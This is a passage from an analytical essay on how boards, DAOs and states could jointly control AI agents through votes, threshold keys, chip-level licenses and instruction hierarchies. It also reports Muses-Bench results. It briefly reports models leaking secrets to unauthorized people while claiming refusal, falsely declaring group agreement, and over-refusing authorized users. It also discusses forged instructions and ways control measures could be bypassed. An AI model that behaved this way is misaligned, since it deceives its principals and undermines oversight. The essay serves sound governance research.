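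Botto's members vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked. *Snapshot Votes* sets a quorum of 500,000 tokens and requires two-thirds of the votes to pass a proposal. *Token Distribution* shows about 31 million tokens in Botto's two staking contracts in November 2024, so the quorum was 1.6 percent of staked tokens. With turnout at the quorum, about 333,000 tokens, roughly 1 percent of those staked, could have passed a proposal.

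Actual turnout has been higher, but it varies a great deal.

| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-78, April 2025: split of income, and a wallet for the AI | 3.42 million | 9.66 million | 26% |
| BIP-78 v2, May 2025: revised split | 1.18 million | 0.02 million | 98% |
| BIP-83 (D), October 2025: discretion for a treasury group | 4.47 million | 0.65 million | 87% |
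| BIP-100, June 2026: delegated voting points | 2.97 million | 0 | 100% |

*BIP-78* (MannyBotto, 2025) proposed sending 5 percent of Botto's income to a wallet that several key-holders would control at first and an AI agent later. Members rejected the package, with nearly three-quarters of the votes against it, but the tally doesn't show which part they disliked. A month later, *BIP-78 v2* (BottoDAO, 2025) passed with about a tenth of the first vote's turnout and a title that no longer mentioned autonomy. Goverland, a site that tracks DAO votes, nevertheless lists the rejected version as "Succeeded". An AI agent that relied on that label would have carried out the rejected proposal.

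After a vote, people carry out the decision outside the blockchain. Botto's documentation names Klingemann, the project's "Guardian", as the only person who works on the AI part of the code. He enforces a rule against direct human interference in the images and adds the capabilities the DAO approves. Since July 2024 he may also add open-source image models without a separate vote, between the three-month periods that divide Botto's work. Each added model gets 15 percent of the voting pool and drops out if its share is below 5 percent at the end of a round.

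ElevenYellow, the software collective that built Botto with Klingemann, has been responsible for the servers. A 2023 proposal on BottoDAO's forum made ElevenYellow a vendor that sets up and maintains the hardware and manages its security. The proposal described much of the operation as centralized. Hudson described himself as part of the collective in Verse's *Is Botto's Art Any Good?*. Moving money out of the treasury takes three of six keys, and according to Botto's *Treasury*, different team members hold them.

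### Workers or owners?

In 2025 the research group INCA posted a critique on Botto's forum, arguing that the weekly vote is data labeling, the same work that hired raters do in preference training, while insiders make the important decisions. INCA called the members the biological workforce of a machine and predicted that whoever controls the servers would prevail over the DAO's votes.

The organizers describe the same arrangement as shared government, and Botto's own account promises decisions that reflect the community's will. But one of them, Hudson, calls the DAO "a plutocratic system". *BIP-100* (MannyBotto, 2026) argues for delegation on the grounds that people can buy power instead of earning it, and that some large holders still overwhelm smaller voters, although many hold back.

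INCA is largely right about labeling, since the votes do train the models. But it calls the work unpaid, although 40 percent of auction revenue goes to voters who stake tokens. Its claim about the servers agrees with the organizers' own documents. It gives no figures for its claim that a wealthy few decide everything else, and the defeat of BIP-78 shows that token holders can at least reject a proposal. It also describes large payments to the main service provider. The 2023 proposal put the provider's costs at about $24,000 a month and offered to waive about $17,000 of that for at least a year. It would be useful to know what the provider has charged since then.

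A June 2026 proposal, *BIP-103* (MannyBotto, 2026), gives the critics some support. It disclosed that, after members had approved only four collections of passes that generate voting points, Botto introduced nine without asking them. Thirteen guest curators also received passes worth 1,575 points a week each instead of payment in tokens. The proposal asked members to approve all this after the fact and promised to ask first in future. The sums may be small, but whoever can issue these passes can change the electorate.

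Several kinds of evidence could decide between the two accounts:

- **Weekly votes.** If the organizers published them with the names removed, anyone could work out how often the winning image would have changed without the ten largest accounts.
- **Insiders' tokens.** The team originally received 20 million tokens. If it had kept and staked all of them, it would have held almost two-thirds of the staked total in November 2024. Formal votes are public, so researchers could match addresses to team members and recount each result without them.
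- **The effect of voting.** Klingemann could train a second taste model without the past year's votes and compare the 350 images each one picks. If the lists were nearly the same, the members' labeling would matter less than either side thinks.
- **A disagreement.** Members would have to pass something the operators oppose. Voting down BIP-78 kept the existing arrangement, which required no one to do anything.

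The last of these comes closest to the test for control. If Klingemann refused to install a model the members had chosen, they could vote to cut the operating budget, which they approve each year. In *BIP-66*, choobie.eth asked for a 17 percent increase for 2024–25. But the team holds the treasury's keys, and nobody else works on the code, so the members could probably get their way only if some of the insiders helped them.

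### What a contract can bind

Replacing the insiders with smart contracts would solve part of this problem. A payment is a change in the ledger, and the contract describes that change completely, so no one has to interpret it afterwards. Every computer on the network can run the same few lines of code and check that the balances are correct.

A learned model's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do with a new input. Botto's members might vote for "more abstract work", but no smart contract can check whether next week's pictures qualify. Someone has to turn the vote into training data or prompts, and the result may only roughly match what the members wanted.

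The contract can still enforce rules around the model. For example, it could store a digital fingerprint of the approved version, so that members would notice if someone substituted another. Botto's documentation mentions discussion of cryptographic proofs that the system followed its stated process, and of opening the code so that others could copy it. These measures would show that the approved model produced an image, but not that the model behaves as members expected when they approved it.

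A contract can also limit what the model can do. If the trading board kept its funds in a contract that released at most 4 million dollars a day, the agent could not exceed the limit however badly it misread its instructions. The programmer would also have to decide how resold shares count towards the limit, which the board had left open. The agent could still make terrible trades within the limit. The method works only for assets on the blockchain, and most shares are in brokerage accounts, where the operations manager's settings would matter again.

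Botto's rejected wallet would have needed the same kind of protection. A contract could have capped the AI agent's monthly spending and restricted whom it paid, but it could not have ensured that the agent spent the money well.

### One person, one vote

Counting people instead of tokens would keep a rich buyer from outvoting everybody else, as long as the DAO can tell people apart. A company board can do this easily, but a DAO identifies voters only by their accounts, which anyone can create for almost nothing. Some DAOs compromise by counting the square root of each member's tokens, so that 10,000 tokens give 100 votes and 100 tokens give 10. But a holder who splits 10,000 tokens evenly among 100 accounts gets 1,000 votes.

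Botto has a version of this weakness. Its training favors many separate voters over one enthusiastic voter, and anyone who logs in gets 100 points, so someone who opened 500 accounts might influence the taste model more than someone with a large stake, unless the organizers noticed.

The computer scientist Bryan Ford has worked for years on "proof of personhood", ways of giving each person exactly one credential without necessarily recording who they are. *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (Ford 2026) describes one method, which relies on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. People gather in a hall, the doors close at a fixed time, and each person gets one token on the way out. Many halls could do this at the same time. Encointer, a project in Zurich, uses in-person meetings, while Idena tried to do it online by having everyone spend the same two minutes solving puzzles that were hard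 for computers.

Idena's puzzles apparently kept out or deterred automated accounts. But between 2019 and 2022 the network filled up with pools whose operators paid real people to take part and controlled their votes. A count of verified humans would not have revealed this.

Botto's new delegation pools also pay people to vote, but give them more freedom. Anyone with 10,000 staked tokens can put their points into a pool and invite others to use them. The operator takes a share of the rewards and the voters split the rest. Members choose which images to vote for, but the operator decides who may join and can remove people mid-round. If operators can see how each member voted, they could keep only those who agree with them.

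Ford proposes to counter vote buying by giving each voter real and fake credentials that look the same to everyone else. Voters get them in a private booth and can later sell a fake one, or give it to someone coercing them, without affecting the count. In a user study he cites, 96 percent of participants understood the idea and 53 percent said they would create a fake credential in real life. The method requires a supervised booth, which would be hard to provide for a DAO whose members live in dozens of countries and may never meet.

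Giving each person one vote would also let a thousand newcomers who invested nothing vote to spend money that others put in. A DAO could instead require two majorities, one of tokens and one of verified people, before anyone changes the AI. The Optimism Collective, which governs a blockchain network, already divides its decisions between a house of token holders and a house of citizens with one vote each. Under a two-majority rule, a group that bought 52 percent of the tokens would still have to persuade most of the people. But either majority could block the other, so the AI would more often keep following an instruction that neither wants.

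## Keys held jointly by the members

If the trading board votes for a limit of 4, the operations manager can still enter 8, because one person with one password can change the agent's settings. A smart contract would prevent this only for money on a blockchain. The board could instead replace the password with a threshold key, a cryptographic key split among its nine members so that any six of them, but no fewer, can use it together. This stops the manager from changing the limit alone, although somebody still has to run the agent after the members have used the key.

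### Points on a curve

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method of splitting a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two members should be able to recover it. Someone marks 7 on the vertical axis of a graph and draws a straight line through it at a random slope, say 2. Each member is then told the height of the line at a different place. The first member gets 9, the second gets 11, and so on up to the ninth, who gets 25. Any two members can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One member alone learns nothing about the secret, since a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

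Two points determine a straight line, three a parabola and four a cubic curve. The board would use a kind of curve that takes six. If five members pool their points, they can draw such a curve through any possible secret, so they learn nothing about the real one. In practice, computers do the arithmetic with whole numbers that return to zero on reaching a large prime, like hours on a clock, which keeps every secret equally likely.

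To use the key, six members have to combine their points on one computer, and whoever runs that computer can keep a copy of the key. Threshold signatures avoid this risk. A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Each member uses a share of the private key to calculate part of a signature on a particular message, such as a limit of 4 until the end of March. Six parts make a complete signature. Nobody ever holds the whole key, provided the members created their shares together instead of getting them from a dealer.

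The signature is valid only for the message the members signed. If the manager changes the 4 to an 8, the check fails, so the manager can delay the board's instruction but can't alter it. The manager might still remove the check from the agent's software, so the board could give the public key to its broker, which would reject any day's trades above the signed limit.

Members also need to see what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without needing to steal any keys, because the key-holders approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer. Whoever controls the screens has much the same power as someone who writes a misleading description of a DAO proposal.

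### Six keys of nine

Raising the number of keys the board requires makes theft harder and blocking easier.

| Keys required | Members who can act | Members who can block | Lost keys the board can survive | Stolen keys that can't change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

When six of nine keys are required, any four members can block a decision by refusing, because only five are left. The board can lose three keys and still act, but then all six remaining members must agree. A thief with five keys can't change the limit, but stealing four is enough to stop everyone else from changing it.

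The number of signatures the key requires should match the number of votes needed to pass a motion. Five members voted to raise the limit from 3 to 4, which was enough to carry the motion. If the key requires six signatures, the motion stalls unless someone who voted against it signs anyway. The board could oblige members to sign any valid result, but no software can force a reluctant member to sign. The board's effective threshold is therefore the higher of the two numbers, and with a six-signature key a majority of five no longer passes the test for control. A five-signature key would preserve the majority's control but protect less well against theft.

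A director who leaves the board still has a share of the key. The remaining members can issue new shares of the same key that don't combine with the old ones, but six old shares still combine with each other, so six former members who kept theirs could sign an instruction. The board can avoid this by replacing the key with an entirely new one every few years. It also has to discourage members from leaving their devices with an assistant for convenience, because an assistant holding six devices would again give one person sole control.

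### Starting and stopping

The board could already let any two members cut the limit to zero between meetings, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken start. Stopping an agent should also take fewer people than starting it because people are hard to reach. If something goes wrong at night and each of the nine members independently has a 50 percent chance of answering the phone within an hour, there is about a 25 percent chance that at least six answer and a 98 percent chance that at least two do.

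The board can also let the agent trade only with a signed permission that expires every Friday and takes six signatures to renew. Four members can then stop the agent by not signing, and nobody can prevent this by cutting off the agent's internet connection. But they may have to wait almost a week for the permission to expire, and in that time an agent with a limit of $4 million a day could trade $20 million.

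The power to shut AI systems down is sometimes more dangerous than leaving them running. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips that work only with a government's license. They suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused. This would protect a country from rivals who want to shut down its computers, but it would also let a dangerous system keep running as long as one of the states would license it.

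Another way is to set different levels of support for starting an AI agent and for letting it continue, as *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes. People affected by the agent spend a special currency on letting it run or on halting it. The scheme measures each side's support by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the total. If five supporters contribute 4 each, their support is 100. A single objector who contributes 36, more than the five combined, has support of only 36, so the agent's net support is 64.

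If an agent needed net support of 60 to start and 20 to continue, this agent could start and keep running until its support fell below 20. The gap prevents small changes of opinion from switching the agent on and off. However, an agent with net support of 30 would keep running even though it could not have started, so the rule makes agents harder to start but not easy to stop. Chandra and colleagues also want a halt to begin a review with due process rather than be an instant kill switch, partly because companies would be more likely to accept that.

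### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) combines votes, shared keys and stop switches in a plan for a group of states. It calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The plan is tentative, and its author expects many details to be wrong.

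Votes would be allocated by ownership share in the project. The United States would get 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. The project would reserve 10 percent for countries that agree not to train frontier models on their own. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries would vote.

Most decisions require only a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. The other countries' votes would never affect these decisions, just as the two funds' votes never mattered in the company whose founder owned 52 percent.

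Major decisions include limits on what the AI's constitution may contain, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers set in training). They require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Any four founders could block one, and so could the United States alone. To pass one, the United States would need five other founders and 14.7 more percentage points of the votes. The other eight founders hold 15 points in total, so if one of the larger ones refused, the United States would need the missing votes from later investors.

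Whether the United States could reach the two-thirds threshold alone depends on which equity counts toward the total. If companies bought all of the 23 percent on sale and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is more than two-thirds. If none of the 23 percent had been sold yet and the reserved 10 percent carried no votes, it would have 52 of 67, or 78 percent. But if the companies' equity counted toward the total, it would have the same effect as votes against every major decision, and countries that together held just over 10 percent could block one.

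The draft treaty at the end of the plan makes votes proportional to equity and denies companies a vote, but doesn't specify whether the companies' equity counts towards the total. It also omits the condition that six founders must agree, so a major decision needs only two-thirds of the vote share. The United States could therefore make major decisions alone, including amending the treaty, under the reading that favors it most. This may be an accident of simplified drafting, and eight other governments would presumably notice it, but it removes the plan's main check on American power.

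The shared keys and the switches are separate from the votes.

| Action | Rule | Enough to do it | Enough to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Simple majority of votes | The United States | The United States |
| Major decision | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | The United States, five other founders and 14.7 more points | The United States, or any four founders |
| Unlocking the weights | Six founders | Any six founders | Any four founders |
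| Stopping the data centers | Every founder has access to the switches | Apparently any one founder | Nobody |

If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founders a part of the key, perhaps using Shamir's method. Unlocking the weights would take six parts. The United States would have more than half of the votes but only one part, so it could not unlock the weights with only four allies, and six other founders could unlock them against its wishes. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over once the project has built AGI. Even if a carelessly written treaty let the United States approve a deployment alone, it would still need five other founders to unlock the model. The draft treaty mentions neither the encryption nor the switches, so negotiators would have to add both.

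The switches matter because half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. If each founder can use them alone, New Zealand could shut down the project, or threaten to, in order to win concessions. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this and suggests that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. That would limit the damage one small country could do, but also its ability to stop a takeover.

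The original Intelsat gives some support to the idea that a dominant country will accept limits. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes but needed another 12.5 points for 14 kinds of important decision. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points, so the Europeans couldn't block these decisions forever. Members made most decisions unanimously. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

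The AGI treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But when the United States gave up votes over a satellite service in 1973, it still needed the cooperation of the countries it shared the service with. A country that controlled AGI might no longer need anyone's cooperation by the time the treaty was renegotiated.

### After the weights are unlocked

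Shared keys control whether anyone can unlock a model's weights, but not what people tell the model afterwards. Suppose six founders unlock a model for medical research. The company that runs it loads the weights onto its computers, writes the model's standing instructions and chooses its tools, so its staff could ask the model to plan a cyberattack. Founders who object can refuse to sign next time, but their keys can't lock a copy that is already running. If an employee has saved the unlocked weights, anyone with that copy can run the model without the founders' keys.

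Whoever runs the unlocked model is therefore an administrator, as the operations manager was. In Forethought's companion note on world government, the project's governing board would have the final say on what the AI is aligned to, so the project would by default control how its AI behaves. This works only if the company's staff carry out the board's decisions faithfully. A model trained to follow a constitution that the founders approved might refuse some improper orders, but the company would also train the model.

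The gap is narrower for the trading board because its instruction is a number that a broker can check. But the broker can't tell whether the manager has asked the agent to buy shares in a friend's company.

### Chips that need several signatures

Some researchers want to build the members' control into the chips that run AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip. The weights could leave the device only in encrypted form, and only approved devices with particular safeguards could unlock them. An operator could then run the model but not copy it or remove the safeguards. It seems possible to make one of the safeguards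 a check that the model's standing instructions carry the members' signatures, which would give the members much more direct control over what the running copy is told.

The second processor can also enforce rules, such as refusing to train a model above a certain size until it passes a safety test. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set these rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that the device should accept an update only if enough of the people or bodies named in advance authorize it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, so a group might let two members tighten a rule but require six to loosen it.

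Aarne and Petrie work out how states might share this power. In their basic version, every major state or bloc must sign a new set of rules, which lasts for perhaps three months. If they can't agree on the next set, a majority can extend the old one, so a single state can't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Unanimity protects each state from the others, which might otherwise slow down a type of chip it uses more than they do. But it also lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are, because even eight states of nine can't change what the chips allow without the ninth.

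The power to extend old rules can also be abused. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers, whose chips could not detect the new rules. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could refuse to extend the rules until the third gave in. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a similar device that numbers everything it signs, which might prevent states from signing two conflicting updates, but they leave the details to further research.

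A simpler proposal uses signatures only to control how much computing an agent gets. Under Chandra and colleagues' scheme, a vote to let an agent run leads to a signed license with a computing budget and an expiry date, and the chip stops when either runs out. A separate safety limit caps the budget no matter how many people support the agent. They recognize that whoever holds the signing key has the real authority, and they suggest splitting the key among representatives of the people affected. A license also does little to control conduct, since a trading agent needs hardly any computing to place one ruinous order. The hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but people must judge whether it did any harm.

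Nobody has yet built a working system of this kind that requires several parties to approve a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, rates the idea as speculative and finds no prototype. Designers haven't settled how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories or what happens when one of them doesn't respond. Off switches inside chips also need further research, though parts of the technology exist. Some Nvidia chips can already prove which firmware, or built-in software, they are running, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip and suggests that several independent bodies could be required to approve the chip's use.

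Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with these controls built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer had started work in October 2026, they would do so between 2030 and 2034. Changing the firmware of existing chips would be faster, but a common security feature lets them run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a quorum of states would depend on one company's signature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on simpler licenses at the same time, to reduce the risks sooner.

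Members would also have to trust whoever makes the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from rival blocs watch the factories and that testers examine one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the testers would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. Each bloc could also supply one of two processors that must agree before the chip works.

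*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even friendly governments may be reluctant to buy chips that others can switch off. It compares shared control of chips to the locks on nuclear weapons, which require several authorized people to agree before anyone can use the weapon. But those people usually serve the same government, whereas shared control of chips would give foreign governments a say in whether a country's own computers work.

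## How an AI reads instructions from several people

A threshold signature can prove that six members approved a limit of 4, and a broker can enforce that number without interpreting it. But a board gives an agent most of its instructions as sentences, such as "keep enough cash for the March payments". The language model inside the agent has to work out what such a sentence means and whether the board decided it.

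### What reaches the model

A chat model receives a series of messages, each labeled with a role. The system message contains the standing instructions, usually from the company that set up the product. User messages come from the person using the product, and assistant messages are the model's own replies. Most formats have only one user role, even when several people are typing.

Yang and colleagues describe the usual workaround of putting everyone's messages into that one role, with a name in front of each. The nine directors' messages then reach the trading agent as a single block of text, with nothing to set the names apart from the rest. If another director starts a line with "Chair:", the model may attribute that line to the chair. The software that assembles the block can remove such lines, but only if it can identify who typed each message.

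The format reflects how developers train models. Most training examples pair one user's request with one answer, and preference training combines everyone's ratings into one score, so a model gets little practice at distinguishing between people. Yang and colleagues want formats that record each person's identity and authority separately from the text. The agent would then know who wrote each message, but "the board has agreed to raise the limit to 8" could still be one member's wishful summary of a meeting.

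### Proving that the board decided

To treat that sentence as an instruction, the agent needs to know that the members voted on this exact motion, that enough of them voted for it, and that no later vote has replaced it. It can't learn any of this from the sentence alone.

The members could sign the resolution digitally. Checking a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which language models do unreliably and an ordinary program does in a fraction of a second. The program would then have to pass the result to the model, and anyone who can write into the conversation could type "signature verified". If the board approved a limit of 8 last year and later returned to 4, someone could also resend the old resolution with its still-valid signature. Each resolution therefore needs a serial number and an expiry date.

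Enforcing the resolution outside the conversation, as the broker does with a signed limit, is safer because no message can affect a separate program. Yang and colleagues also favor external checks over written rules that the model is trusted to follow. An external program can enforce amounts, dates and lists of permitted markets, but not an instruction to trade prudently.

For instructions of that kind, the board could reserve a channel only for resolutions, such as a part of the system message that only the vote-counting program can edit. The agent would treat everything else, including messages from the chair, as opinion. This passes the test for control only if the operations manager can't edit the channel, switch off the program or replace the agent with a copy that has no such channel or program. Somebody else would have to maintain the system, perhaps an outside firm that answers to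 the whole board.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also train their models whom to obey. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude generally trusts Anthropic most and users least, though users have some protections that operators can't remove.

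Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation. On the trading company's system, whoever writes the system message is the operator, and Claude should treat that person much like a fairly trusted employer. Directors who type questions are users, whom Claude should treat by default like adult members of the public. A board that votes but types nothing isn't part of the conversation. If the operations manager writes the system message, he or she could have more authority over the agent than all nine directors combined, despite having no vote.

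An operator can change this by giving a user as much trust as it has itself, or by telling Claude to believe what users say about their occupations. In the same way, a company could put one director in charge of the trading limit and another in charge of reports, or write the board's voting rule into the system message. But anyone who can edit the system message can also take these powers away.

Askell and colleagues tell Claude to be wary of unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator or from Anthropic. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. Under this rule, an unverified message could lower the trading agent's limit to 2 but not raise it to 8. The rule probably suits conversation better than trading, where a competitor might profit from a forged instruction to stop.

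If the manager forwards the minutes of a meeting, Claude should treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands. This protects Claude from forged documents, but it also means that a genuine resolution binds Claude only if a principal has told Claude to follow it.

Anthropic is itself a group, and the constitution gives the final say on safety to the company's official decision-making processes rather than to any one employee. An employee who tried to retrain Claude without authorization would not be a legitimate source of instructions. This makes Anthropic close to a collective principal, but Claude has little means of checking whether anyone followed the official processes. By default, it should assume that it isn't talking to Anthropic. The company's processes shape Claude mainly through training, which doesn't depend on Claude recognizing them.

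OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by a "chain of command". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. No conversation can override root-level rules. All users share a level, so the order helps when a company and its customer disagree, but not when two directors disagree as users.

In October 2025 OpenAI added that models may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An agent told to follow the board's register of resolutions could therefore act on an entry in it. The register would be the tool, and its authority would again come from whoever told the agent to consult it.

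Board members can now talk to ChatGPT together in one chat. FutureCIO's *OpenAI rolls out group chats in ChatGPT* reports that up to 20 people can join and that ChatGPT can help them settle debates. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's notice, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on memory, personalization and human oversight but does not mention group conversations.

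Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes a voting body in its order of authority. Anthropic's principals are the company, operators and users, while OpenAI's levels run from its own rules down to the instructions of individual users. A business can still write "act only when five of these nine people agree" into its instructions, and the model might follow that. In both companies' defense, human contractors rarely ask to see a board's minutes either. But a board can't rely on a model's training to protect it from the person who writes the instructions.

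### Testing models with several users

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of tests, to measure how well models apply rules of this kind. They start from a weighted sum of the users' satisfaction, and each test fixes the weights or the permissions in advance.

1. **Conflicting instructions.** Between two and ten users make requests, and each has a level of authority. A higher user's request beats a lower one's whenever they conflict. The researchers scored how well the model chose which requests to accept, and separately how well it carried them out, using requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.
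2. **Access to secrets.** The model guards something confidential, such as salary data, and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get it by claiming false authorization, applying pressure or playing a role. One score measures how many unauthorized people got nothing, and another how many authorized people got what they asked for.
3. **Scheduling a meeting.** Everyone's wishes count equally, and the time must suit every required participant. In half of the 216 cases, people reveal some of their constraints only when the model asks.

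These are the scores out of 100 for three of the stronger of the 26 models.

| Model | Carrying out requests, users agree | Carrying out requests, users conflict | Secrets kept | Authorized requests served | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

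GLM-5.3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the best average of the 26 models. It lost only three points when users disagreed. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled in that case, from 5.8 to 13.2 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9 on choosing which requests to accept, so it had more trouble carrying them out. It also kept nearly every secret, partly by refusing people who were entitled to an answer.

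Models tended to protect private information less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In one conversation, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorized request, then later gave the same person a secret session number while still stating that access was forbidden.

A leak of this kind could help a chair who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, since the chair needs to know the highest limit the median member will accept. If members discuss their views privately with a shared agent, the chair may be able to learn this from the agent over ten rounds of friendly questions.

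Yang and colleagues also tested whether four of the models, all older than those in the table, did better with a registry of the users' verified identities and authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change. In another trial, they displayed job titles next to the authority levels and gave the most junior person the highest level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, apparently because it partly relied on the titles, while the other three hardly changed. A model that partly relies on titles might give the chair more weight than one vote should carry, even with accurate records of who may decide what.

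The four models' success rates in the scheduling test improved most, by 15 to 32 points, when a single organizer answered for everyone using the same calendars. A board could make its agent more reliable in the same way by appointing one person to talk to it, but that person would be well placed to replace the board's wishes with their own.

Models can also misjudge whether a group agrees. Llama-3-70B, one of the weakest models in the study, declared that six people had settled on Wednesday at 10:30 after one of them said that time was impossible. If members vote by chatting with the agent, an ordinary program should count the votes.

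Another model simulated the users in the second and third tests. Replacing it with a weaker one lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points, so the absolute scores for meetings mean less than the comparisons. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases from these two tests mostly plausible. Yang and colleagues note the more basic limitation that they tested whether models comply with explicit rules of authority, not whether models can combine people's preferences. A high score therefore suggests that an agent could apply a rule the board has chosen, but is not evidence that it could replace the vote.

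### Who decides what a vague resolution means

An agent may know that a resolution is valid but not what its words require. Suppose the limit is 4 and someone moves that the agent may trade up to 8 "in exceptional circumstances". The member who prefers 4 supports the motion, expecting such circumstances once in several years. The members who prefer 6, 7, 8 and 10 also support it, expecting them several times a month. The motion passes by five to four, but only because nobody has defined "exceptional". Compromises are often vague for this reason, and they leave the real decision to whoever applies them.

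One morning, share prices fall by 3 percent and the agent considers selling $7 million of shares. It could read the resolution literally, interpret it by what the majority was trying to achieve, or refer the question back to the board.

Members can predict a literal reading. But if the limit counts sales as well as purchases, an agent that buys 4 million dollars of the wrong shares by mistake can't sell them until the next day, which presumably no member intended. The literal meaning of "exceptional" also doesn't settle the question about the falling market. If prices have fallen that far on five of the last 250 trading days, the agent still has to decide whether that is rare enough to count.

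The majority's purpose seems a better guide, but there are two majorities. Four of the five members who passed the motion would allow the sale, so an agent that serves the winning side would sell. The whole board would reject the sale by five to four, because the member who prefers 4 would join the four who voted against the motion. Serving the whole board fits the test for control better, since it gives the answer the members would give if asked. But the agent has to predict their votes, and members can try to influence the prediction. The member who prefers 10 might send the agent a note the day after the vote, saying everyone was pleased that a 3 percent fall would count. It would help if the agent relied only on the motion and any explanation that the members had in front of them when they voted.

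Askell and colleagues want Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, reading requests neither too literally nor too liberally and considering the goals behind them. This is sensible advice for one person's request. It also works for a board when the members share a purpose, as they probably do about undoing a mistaken purchase, but on the sale they have no common goal for the agent to find.

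Claude's guidance is to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but an agent working for a board must choose whom to ask. The operations manager could answer in ten minutes, but then the manager would have made the decision instead of the board. The board meets four times a year. If one order in a thousand raises a doubt, the agent will collect about 62 questions between meetings, far more than nine people can discuss properly, though it could group similar ones so that each answer becomes a rule. An elected committee could deal with urgent questions if the board has given it that power.

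The agent also needs a reading to follow while it waits. Keeping to 4 million seems cautious, because the agent can sell the other 3 million later but can't undo a sale. It is also the reading that five of the nine board members prefer. But the shares may lose another 5 percent before anyone replies. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the side effects of their actions, and in a falling market both selling and waiting have side effects.

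Referring a question back also gives the agent some power over the agenda. "May I protect the company from further losses?" and "May I trade nearly twice the usual limit?" could both accurately describe the same sale, but they might get different answers. The board could require in advance that each question state the amount, the limit in force and what will happen if nobody replies.

For most boards, a mixture would probably work best. The agent could read numbers and definitions literally, depart from the literal reading only to avoid a result that no member could have wanted, and refer everything else to the board, including resolutions that contradict each other. It should record every reading it adopts, and each one should lapse unless the board confirms it at the next meeting. Otherwise its readings could become policy without a vote, like the operations manager's answers during a long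 vacancy.

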